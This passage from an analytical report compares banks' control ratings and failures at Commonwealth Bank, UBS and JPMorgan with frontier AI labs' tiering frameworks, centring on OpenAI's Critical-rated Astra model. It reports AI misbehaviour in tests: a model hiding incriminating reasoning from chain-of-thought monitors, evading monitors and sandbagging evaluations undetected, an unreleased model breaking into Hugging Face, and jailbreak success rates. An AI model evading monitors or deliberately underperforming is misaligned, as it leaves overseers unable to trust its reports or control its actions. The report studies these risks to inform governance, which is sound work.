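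Testing provides the same evidence much faster. If the company sends 149 fake invoices through both controls and none gets through, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of wrong payments get past both, which is the level the agent needs for the low tier. But even good controls will often fail this test. If they miss 1% of wrong payments, as the company believes, at least one of the 149 fakes will get through about 78% of the time.

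With a larger test of 1,000 fake invoices, the company could accept up to 12 misses and still claim a miss rate below 2% with 95% confidence. Controls that miss 1% would pass this test about four times in five.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the invoices the agent will see later. A thousand copies of the same crude fake are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Fraudsters also don't choose their methods at random, and one who finds an invoice that gets past both controls will probably send more like it.

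The large banks that Curti and Migueis studied averaged about 240 losses a quarter, so a change in that number could reveal a problem fairly quickly. A new agent may have no recorded losses for months, either because its controls are excellent or by luck.

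## What audits and inquiries found inside banks

After a large failure, investigators in a public inquiry can compare a bank's private control ratings with its audit reports and committee papers. Inquiries into failures at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, UBS and JPMorgan Chase all found that staff who checked controls had already reported a relevant weakness, but the bank kept relying on the control.

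### Commonwealth Bank: three failed audits

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks, ordered an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, the largest of them. AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, had just sued the bank for breaking anti-money-laundering law. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018) concluded in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* that the bank's system for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice".

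The bank's ratings looked acceptable if you saw only residual risk. At the end of 2017, it rated 4.2% of its residual risks as high or very high, which was within its own limit. But it also rated almost 12% of the key controls on its inherently high risks as marginal or unsatisfactory, above its own warning level of 10%. For security and for resilience (keeping systems running), the share was above 20%.

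Laker and colleagues pointed out that totals like these can hide a problem with a single crucial control. In December 2017, four months after AUSTRAC sued, fewer than 10% of the key controls on financial crime were rated poor.

Internal auditors issued "Red" reports, their worst grade, on money laundering in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the second, they wrote that work on an earlier finding "has not progressed due to a lack of ownership", and in the third they found many of the old problems still open. In December 2014 they reported that staff had closed four out of five money-laundering issues without fully dealing with the risk.

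The bank didn't formally reassess its level of risk in response to the Red reports. Most members of the board's audit committee saw only summaries. The committee discussed the second report in August 2015 but didn't ask the board's risk committee to consider its implications for the bank. The risk committee's regular papers first reflected the seriousness of the problem in November 2016, when the risk department ranked money-laundering compliance as the bank's top operational risk. One person told the inquiry that people at the bank assumed controls were satisfactory because losses had been low.

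The most visible failure was in an automatic control at Commonwealth Bank. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more, and the bank's software identified them by their transaction codes. In 2012 the bank introduced a new code for its cash deposit machines, but nobody added it to the reporting software. By the time the bank noticed in 2015, more than 53,000 reports were late. In June 2018 it agreed to pay A$700 million to settle a case brought by the regulator AUSTRAC.

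APRA also added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The bank gave APRA a legally enforceable promise to fix the problems (APRA, 2018), and more than three years later it announced that it had completed the repair plan (Commonwealth Bank, 2021).

### UBS: alerts that went to the wrong people

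After a rogue trader caused a huge loss at the French bank Société Générale in January 2008, UBS reviewed whether the same could happen to it. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, UBS's operational risk staff found no weakness that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long. But they found that reports on cancelled and amended trades weren't exposing unusual patterns, and that supervisors lacked useful information. They also suggested a separate review of controls over trading in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), because that business was more complex.

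Their second review, in December 2010, was more favourable. UBS had since built the Supervisory Control Portal, a computer system that sent supervisors reports and alerts about trades. The reviewers credited the portal with improving the detection of unusual trading and the supervision of traders. They dropped the idea of an ETF review because internal auditors had recently covered the desk.

Those auditors had already found problems with the portal. In June 2010 they reported that supervisors didn't always receive the reports they needed, and that the compliance department wasn't monitoring how supervisors used the portal to deal with irregular alerts. But they graded these problems as medium risk. Under UBS's rules, medium-risk problems didn't go to the board's committees, and auditors could close them on evidence that someone had done the work, without testing whether it had succeeded.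 The auditors were satisfied that UBS had resolved them all. In July 2011 they raised a more serious finding, about whether the portal was receiving complete data, and management had until 31 December to act.

On 14 September, UBS discovered a $2.3 billion loss, mainly on stock-index futures. A trader on its ETF desk had hidden the positions behind fictitious trades. The desk had moved to a new division in April, under a supervisor in the United States, but the bank's portal still sent its report on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades to the old supervisor in London. The same report for futures didn't work until 26 August, and after that the portal sent it only to the traders themselves.

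Other controls detected signs of trouble. The desk exceeded its risk limits four times in June and July, and its revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011. Reconciliations also found trades with no matching counterparty. Staff mostly accepted the trader's explanations or didn't ask for any.

Investigators later traced the concealment to December 2008, five months after the first review. It had therefore been going on for two years when the second review praised the portal.

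The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million. Switzerland's regulator restricted risk-taking at UBS's investment bank and barred it from making acquisitions, according to Family Wealth Report's *FSA Fines UBS, Swiss Regulator Keeps Bank Under Watch*.

### JPMorgan: a new model that halved the measured risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 the office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. A task force of the bank's managers reported on the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer report that March.

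The bank rated the office's risk by value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The office was over its limit in January 2012. Late that month it switched to a new model, and the estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio had not become safer, and its face value grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March.

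The bank's model reviewers had approved the new model after limited testing and without comparing its results with the old model's. They knew staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, called the process error-prone, and told the office to automate it, but according to the task force, nobody followed up. One spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as its designer had intended, which probably made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

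The bank had other warnings. In December 2010 the OCC had formally told the office to document its investment policies and decisions. Between January and April 2012, the office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Internal auditors rated its market-risk and valuation practices "needs improvement" at the end of March, after traders had built most of the positions. Regulators later fined the bank about $920 million.

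### What the three cases share

| | Commonwealth Bank | UBS | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank left a known weakness open | Yes, money-laundering findings from 2013 were still open in 2016 | Yes, the July 2011 finding was not due for repair until December | Yes, the manual spreadsheets |
| The bank credited a control or repair that nobody had properly tested | Yes, staff closed findings without fixing them | Yes, the alert portal | Yes, the new model |
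| One control supported several favourable judgements | Not shown | Yes, two of the improvements claimed in 2010 | Yes, the office's limit and the bank-wide limit both used the model's results |
| An audit warning failed to change the bank's view of its risk | Yes, for about three years | Yes, the December 2010 review was favourable despite the June audit | Unclear, because the audit came so late |

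The clearest pattern is that banks counted repairs as complete too early. At Commonwealth Bank, auditors who checked closed issues found that business units had not fully removed the risk in 12% of them in the first half of 2016 and 8% in the second half. Most repairs were sound, but a bank that raises a control's rating as soon as somebody marks the repair finished will be wrong about one time in ten.

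At UBS, auditors could accept the repairs to the portal without testing them because they had graded its problems as medium. The company with the invoice agent would limit its evidence in the same way if it used the agent's tier to decide whether to retest a repaired control.

The company could easily repeat UBS's mistake. Its automatic check might flag a suspicious payment but send the alert to an employee who changed jobs in April. The check would still work when engineers tested it, and the new approver would stop any bad payment that reached them. Someone has to send a fake invoice through the whole process and see whether it gets paid to find the fault. The company should repeat that test whenever the agent changes department, because a reorganisation can break a control without anyone changing its software.

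### Would an inherent-only rule have helped?

A rule that ignored controls when setting the tier would probably have made the most difference at UBS. The reviewers dropped the special ETF review because the desk had been through another audit. Under that rule, the desk's complexity and its freedom to trade with the bank's money could have kept it in a high tier and subject to regular tests, regardless of what the reviewers thought of the portal.

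This would have worked only if the assessor had also ignored the desk's trading limits, which were $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. An assessor who assumed those limits would hold might have thought a $2.3 billion loss impossible.

At JPMorgan, whether a tier based on inherent risk rose or fell would have depended on how the bank measured that risk. The faulty model estimated the risk of the positions themselves, so a tier based on value-at-risk would have fallen even if the bank gave no credit for controls. A tier based on the portfolio's face value would have risen, because that value tripled in three months. A modelling error can't halve face value, though it is a crude measure because positions can offset each other.

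A rule based only on inherent risk would probably have changed little at Commonwealth Bank. The bank already recorded which of its risks were inherently high, and its auditors had told it three times that the money-laundering controls were failing. More testing would have repeated that finding. A more useful rule would have raised the tier after a failed audit and kept it there until someone had tested the repair. The deposit machines may be an exception. According to AUSTRAC, the bank introduced them without first assessing their money-laundering risk, and any rule based on inherent risk would have required that assessment.

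### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries follow failures, so these cases don't show how often a bank with open audit findings gets into trouble. If 50 banks had alert systems as faulty as UBS's and one of them employed a rogue trader, investigators would describe that bank's system in detail, and the public would never hear about the other 49.

Warnings are also easier to recognize in hindsight. In early 2018, Commonwealth Bank's risk database held about 6,000 risks, 9,000 incidents and 3,000 issues. A manager reading the list in 2014 would have found it much harder to pick out the important ones than someone reading it after a lawsuit. That difficulty is a weaker excuse for overlooking three reports on the same subject that all received the worst possible grade.

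The ratings that Laker and colleagues quote date from December 2017, after the bank had begun repairs, so they don't show how it rated its money-laundering controls in 2013. UBS's 2008 and 2010 reviews are closer to ratings made before a failure, although they were written conclusions, not scores. American regulators fined Citigroup in 2020 for weak risk management and controls and again in 2024 for slow repairs, but their public orders are less useful here because they describe the failings without the bank's own ratings.

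The investigators weren't all independent either. JPMorgan's task force consisted of its own managers, and the FSA reached its findings in a settlement that gave UBS a 30% discount on its fine. Still, both sets of findings are unflattering to the banks, and JPMorgan's managers had little reason to invent a spreadsheet error.

### New American limits on examiners' criticism

Bank examiners are another source of outside evidence about controls, and since 2 November 2026 many American examiners have had less freedom to criticise them. Their main formal criticism is the "matter requiring attention", which a bank must correct. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises a rule that it issued in August with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners at the two agencies may now issue a matter requiring attention only in these circumstances:

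- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to.
- The bank has departed from those standards in a way that could reasonably be expected to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.
- The bank has broken a banking or banking-related law.

For lesser weaknesses, examiners can offer only a "supervisory observation", which the bank doesn't have to act on or show to its board. The rule's full text in the Federal Register (2026) bars examiners from tracking whether the bank makes any change, and from turning an observation into a formal criticism just because the bank has repeatedly ignored it. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*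 (2026).

The agencies argue that examiners and directors have limited attention and should focus it on the risks most likely to make a bank fail. They point to March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks failed after depositors rushed to withdraw uninsured money. They note that examiners have often kept criticisms open long after the bank fixed the problem. The OCC expects to issue fewer formal criticisms, which it thinks will save banks more than $100 million a year. The head of the American Bankers Association said in a statement quoted by Banking Dive that the rule would bring "needed certainty".

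Commonwealth Bank's experience gives this argument some support. Its guide to managing operational risk was 119 pages long, and until August 2017 two of its five main measures of operational and compliance risk tracked how quickly staff recorded incidents or reported breaches. The bank put a lot of work into process while its money-laundering controls were failing.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and four other Democrats asked the agencies in February to withdraw the proposal (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They argued in their letter that at a very large bank, waiting until material harm was likely "could be catastrophic". They added that examiners often can't quantify how likely an imprudent practice is to cause harm, Banking Dive reported. They also objected that the test mainly covers harm to the bank itself. A bank with little exposure of its own could therefore sell toxic products to others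 without facing criticism, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*.

The agencies reply that examiners can issue a matter requiring attention even when harm isn't likely. They require likely harm only for the more serious finding of an "unsafe or unsound practice". They say examiners could have used the new standard in 2022 to criticise Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates. But the OCC concedes that the narrower standard "could delay the identification of supervisory risks", although it considers this unlikely.

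Both sides cite the 2023 bank failures. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to FFIEC CAMELS Proposal* (2026), about a related plan to change bank ratings, quotes the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman saying that supervisors had failed to understand and act on the material risks. The letter's signatories agree that supervision needs to be stronger, so the dispute is about whether narrower supervisory criticism will strengthen it.

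The rule also makes residual risk part of deciding whether to criticise a control formally. Examiners judging the seriousness of a cybersecurity weakness must consider "compensating controls", other controls that might limit the damage. If those controls are weaker than they appear, a serious weakness may get no formal criticism.

The new standard would have treated the three older cases differently. Commonwealth Bank's late reports would still qualify for formal criticism, because the agencies count money-laundering rules as banking law, but only after the bank had broken those rules. The OCC's 2010 instruction to JPMorgan to document its investment decisions would probably be an observation today, though the formal instruction didn't prevent the loss either. To criticize UBS formally for sending alerts to the wrong supervisor, an examiner would have had to argue that a desk with $9 million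 in annual revenue could materially harm one of the world's largest banks.

Most AI agents would be in the same position as that desk. If both of the invoice agent's controls failed, the loss would be $5 million a year, which is trivial for a large bank. The agencies say they will look more closely at individual business lines in riskier banks, but not at narrow products that are immaterial to the bank as a whole. An examiner who noticed the failed controls could mention them in an observation, and the bank's own staff would then decide whether to fix them.

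## How frontier AI labs tier their models

Frontier AI labs write most of their own tiering rules. They usually tier a model by its capability. This is narrower than inherent risk, because the same model could run both the notes agent and the invoice agent. OpenAI is the most useful example because it rewrote its rule in 2025 and then had to apply the new version to a model in the highest tier.

### OpenAI's 2023 rule: test again with the safeguards on

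OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would give each danger two scores, each low, medium, high or critical. The pre-mitigation score was for the model without safeguards, including versions specially trained for misuse, and the post-mitigation score was for the model with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI (2025) still described this as its rule in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

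This was already a kind of two-rating rule, because the pre-mitigation score determined how carefully OpenAI guarded the model against theft. The weakness was in how OpenAI planned to measure the second rating, by running the same capability tests on both versions of the model and comparing the results. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test even if it is capable of answering every question. Its low score shows that it refuses questions worded like those in the test. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the refusal (a jailbreak), or who steals the model and retrains it, may still get the answers.

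The company with the invoice agent would make the same mistake if it asked the agent to pay an obvious fraudster, saw it decline, and recorded that the agent couldn't make payments.

### The 2025 rule: capability first, safeguards second

OpenAI replaced the rule in April 2025. Its list of changes called rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

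In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI tiers its models by capability, and no safeguard can lower the tier. It measures capability on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more capability from the same model.

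OpenAI's Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a separate Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. For each safeguard, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure and a level it must reach. The framework's examples include the effort expert attackers need to get past a safeguard and the time OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

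OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for them. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test its safeguards, but it decides when that is worthwhile. So safeguards can't change the tier, but the company still judges its own controls when deciding on a release, as banks do.

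Safeguards can also reduce the amount of testing. The framework covers a new deployment if it might cross a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or stress tests because they can reuse earlier ones. Reuse is sensible when the new model resembles the old one, but the old tests may be out of date if the new model is better at getting around safeguards. The framework addresses this problem only partly, by listing the ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research.

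Critics disagreed about whether the new rule was stricter. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the rule's structure clearly better, but objected that it hardly specified how sure OpenAI had to be that safeguards worked. Without that, a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk isn't much of a commitment. The 2023 rule had at least named a score the model must not exceed. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split safety experts, and highlighted a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and it must remain more protective than the competitor.

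That clause makes the required safeguards depend partly on what other companies do, but it doesn't change the model's tier. An outsider can therefore at least see that OpenAI has accepted weaker protection for a model it still rates as dangerous.

### Astra: a Critical model that OpenAI released

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that the release had broken the company's own safety commitments and, in doing so, a new California law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

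On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. Without waiting for a firm answer, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Delays and computing demands of that size explain why a lab might want good safeguards to lower its model's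 tier.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

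In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other systems would screen requests, watch for unauthorised actions and stop them, and only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It remained in the Critical tier, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework requires safeguards even when only the company's own staff use the model.

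The 2023 rule might well have allowed the release too. A model that refuses 91.5% of requests meant to trick it would probably refuse nearly all the plainly worded questions in a capability test, so it could have earned a post-mitigation score of medium. That score would have hidden the importance of the other 8.5%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and this estimate ignores safeguards other than the model's own refusals. But a determined attacker can keep trying, so an average refusal rate is a poor measure of what they could achieve.

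### What the Critical tier didn't settle

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August, after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the document. It had paused part of Astra's training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

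In OpenAI's defence, it acted while the Critical rating was still only a possibility. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had also said that a Critical model's safeguards must prevent attackers from misusing the model, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. But it published those requirements in the same post in which it concluded that Astra met them, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard was demanding. The capability tier established that Astra needed unusually good safeguards, but OpenAI still decided how good they had to be.

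Some of OpenAI's evidence about the safeguards was unfavourable. One safeguard monitors the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers told it to do so during certain sabotage tasks. Without such instructions, it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

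This result complicates the formula for residual risk, which treats inherent risk and control effectiveness as separate numbers, because a more capable model can both raise inherent risk and make controls less effective. Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a newer model, and this doubles its inherent risk to $10 million because the agent can now handle more kinds of payment. If the new model also gets past the controls twice as often, their effectiveness falls from 99% to 98%. The residual risk then quadruples from $50,000 to $200,000, while a company that updated only the inherent rating would expect $100,000.

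### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI has since begun to move towards safety cases, which Feakins and colleagues describe as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because arguments about AI aren't yet as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

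According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the guidelines, several senior people, such as a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The executives responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run would stop automatically.

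Individual vetoes would be a real change from the 2025 framework, in which one executive could overrule the advisory group. But all the reviewers would still work for OpenAI and might rely on the same test results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

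A safety case is mostly an argument about residual risk, so it could replace a simple control rating, but the result would still depend on controls. The important question is whether a convincing case can also reduce future checking. Under the September guidelines, every frontier training run would need documentation, however good its safeguards were. This is similar to the approach in ISO 26262, the car safety standard.

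### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed early lab policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that each lab tested for the full extent of a model's capabilities and set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The labs also borrowed from one another. OpenAI acknowledged that its two reports paralleled Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework had influenced which capabilities it tracked.

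The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had capability thresholds that triggered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level standards. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards met the standard. That month, Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons. OpenAI later treated Astra the same way.

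Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, worked similarly. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, described abilities that could cause severe harm without safeguards. Before releasing a model that had reached a threshold, the company had to write a safety case that one of its governance bodies found adequate.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave safeguards more credit by letting them lower a model's tier, much as they could lower OpenAI's post-mitigation score. Meta rated a model by how much it would help someone carry out a specified catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Meta wouldn't release a High model, meaning one that helped substantially, but senior leaders could approve the release if safeguards reduced the risk to Moderate. Meta released many of its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone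 to download. Users can remove refusals from such a model by retraining it, so a rating that counted those refusals as a safeguard could soon be wrong.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and by late 2026 the threshold applied if the company either observed or expected the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models.

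Counting expected progress is useful because some safeguards take months to build, and a lab that waits until it has measured a dangerous capability may already be running the model internally without them. But counting expected progress also makes the tier a forecast, which the lab's managers can adjust more easily than a test result. In this case the forecast supported more caution, and a company about to sell shares had little obvious reason to exaggerate it.

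### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. Developers who sign it define "systemic risk tiers" for each large-scale danger. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capability, but developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk or of how inclined a model is to behave in a certain way. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer plans ahead for it. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria.

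The developer considers safeguards when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its estimates are wrong or the safeguards work less well than expected. If it can't show that the risk is acceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.

OpenAI applies this method in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), introduced in May to explain how it complies with the code and California's law. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top cyber tier uses nearly the same words as the Critical threshold that Astra met. OpenAI then considers the likelihood and scale of the harm that would remain after safeguards, and doesn't release the model if that residual risk is too high. It also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. The invoice agent's owner could usefully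 write a similar note, such as "This rating no longer applies if the agent changes department."

The document covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. Its tiers are less complete than the framework's. OpenAI has no developed tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing before release, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

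The tiers for loss of control also make safeguards hard to separate from capability. A model can reach the second tier partly by reliably evading detection, including by systems that read its reasoning. A model that is better at defeating this monitoring therefore has a higher inherent risk. OpenAI reported that Astra "can sometimes evade" its monitors when told to, which is the same kind of ability but less reliable than the tier describes.

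| Rule | What sets the tier | What safeguards can change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Scores before and after mitigation | The post-mitigation score, and so permission to release | Leadership and the board, with internal advice |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability | Permission to release, or to develop a Critical model | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
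| Anthropic, 2025 | Capability | Permission to proceed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Capability | Permission to release | A company governance body |
| Meta, 2025 | How much the model helps cause a specified catastrophe | The tier itself | Senior leaders |
| EU code, 2025 | Mainly capability | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

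### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Most of these rules use capability as a substitute for risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung ask whether labs should limit risk directly. For example, a lab might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled, because people ultimately care about harm. A capability threshold could be too strict if society has good defences against an attack, or too loose if it has none.

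But risk is much harder to estimate than capability. To calculate the risk from Astra, OpenAI would need to know how many criminals would try to use it, how many would get past the safeguards, and what they would attack. To rate its capability, OpenAI could give it a browser and see whether it broke out. The three researchers therefore recommend that labs choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if they became more reliable.

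Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed in 2025 that tiers should reflect expected harm, which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. This would put different dangers on one scale, so that a lab could compare a likely but moderate cyberattack with an unlikely pandemic. But the probability of the pandemic would be hard to estimate. Even with decades of records, banks couldn't verify their risk models for losses that occur once in 1,000 years, and AI labs have a much shorter history and AI models that change every few months.

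Both proposals start from an acceptable level of harm, but they differ on whether a lab should estimate harm anew for every model or only once, when setting a threshold. Estimating it for every model uses more information, but it also gives the lab a chance to adjust its assumptions whenever a valuable product is close to the limit.

Neither method shows that the safeguards attached to a threshold are sufficient. Lily Stelling and colleagues, who evaluated AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025, asked for proof that, once a model crosses a threshold, the required safeguards keep residual risk within the company's stated tolerance. Such proof would also address AI Lab Watch's complaint about OpenAI. A lab would have to say how much risk it accepts and explain why, for example, its chosen refusal rate keeps a Critical model's risk below that amount. OpenAI's announcements about Astra gave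 the refusal rate but no numerical limit on risk to compare it with.

### When the capability rating is too low

A capability tier protects people only if the lab measures capability well. Testers may use poor prompts or weak supporting software, or stop before the model has had enough time. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If tests underestimate a dangerous model, even a rule that gives no credit to controls could put it in a low tier, and the lab might then build hardly any controls.

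When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Astra passed its own cybersecurity tests at the highest level, and the finding doesn't mean that it hid its abilities there. But a low score from a similar model would be weaker evidence than it used to be. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests either testing in a way that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

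Tests can also miss problems without any deception. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff who used it saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built better tests. These failures concerned the model's behaviour rather than its skills, but a short test could also miss a skill that appears only after many hours of work.

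Errors in estimating an agent's capability also affect its residual rating, because residual risk is calculated from inherent risk. Suppose the invoice agent's true inherent risk is $10 million and its controls are 95% effective, but the company estimates $5 million and 99%. The true residual risk is $500,000, ten times the $50,000 the company recorded. A residual-only rule would place the agent two tiers below the one its inherent risk warrants, while an inherent-only rule would still place it in the high tier despite the mistake. When an error is large enough to cross a tier boundary, it matters more under an inherent-only rule, because the company has no second rating to check it against.

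Labs can reduce the danger of placing a model in too low a tier by choosing the higher tier when they are unsure. OpenAI did this with Astra on 7 August, and Anthropic did it with Claude Opus 4. Some models will get expensive safeguards they don't need as a result. The rule also doesn't help when a lab is confident in a bad test, because the lab will see no reason to move the model out of the lower tier.

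Outside review can catch some of those cases. In November 2026, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR had seen internal data for a separate assessment, published on 5 November, in which it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Five days after that assessment was published, Anthropic made the filing in which it stated that it had met its threshold.

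The error was in the same direction as in the banks' record, where outsiders usually judged controls less favourably than the banks did, but it concerned capability rather than controls. This is one case at one lab, and acceleration is harder to measure than whether a model can break into a browser. Other researchers also can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

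OpenAI has also begun to use outside evaluators. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These evaluations mostly check residual risk. METR's finding about Anthropic is a reason to have outsiders check capability ratings too, since a lab that rates a model too low may never write a Safeguards Report for anyone to review.

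## What safeguard tests and incidents show about AI agents

AI agents have no loss records like the banks', so the evidence about their safeguards comes from tests and a few incidents that companies chose to disclose. Some safeguards scored very well in tests but did much worse when the attack, the model or the setting changed.

### One monitor, two very different scores

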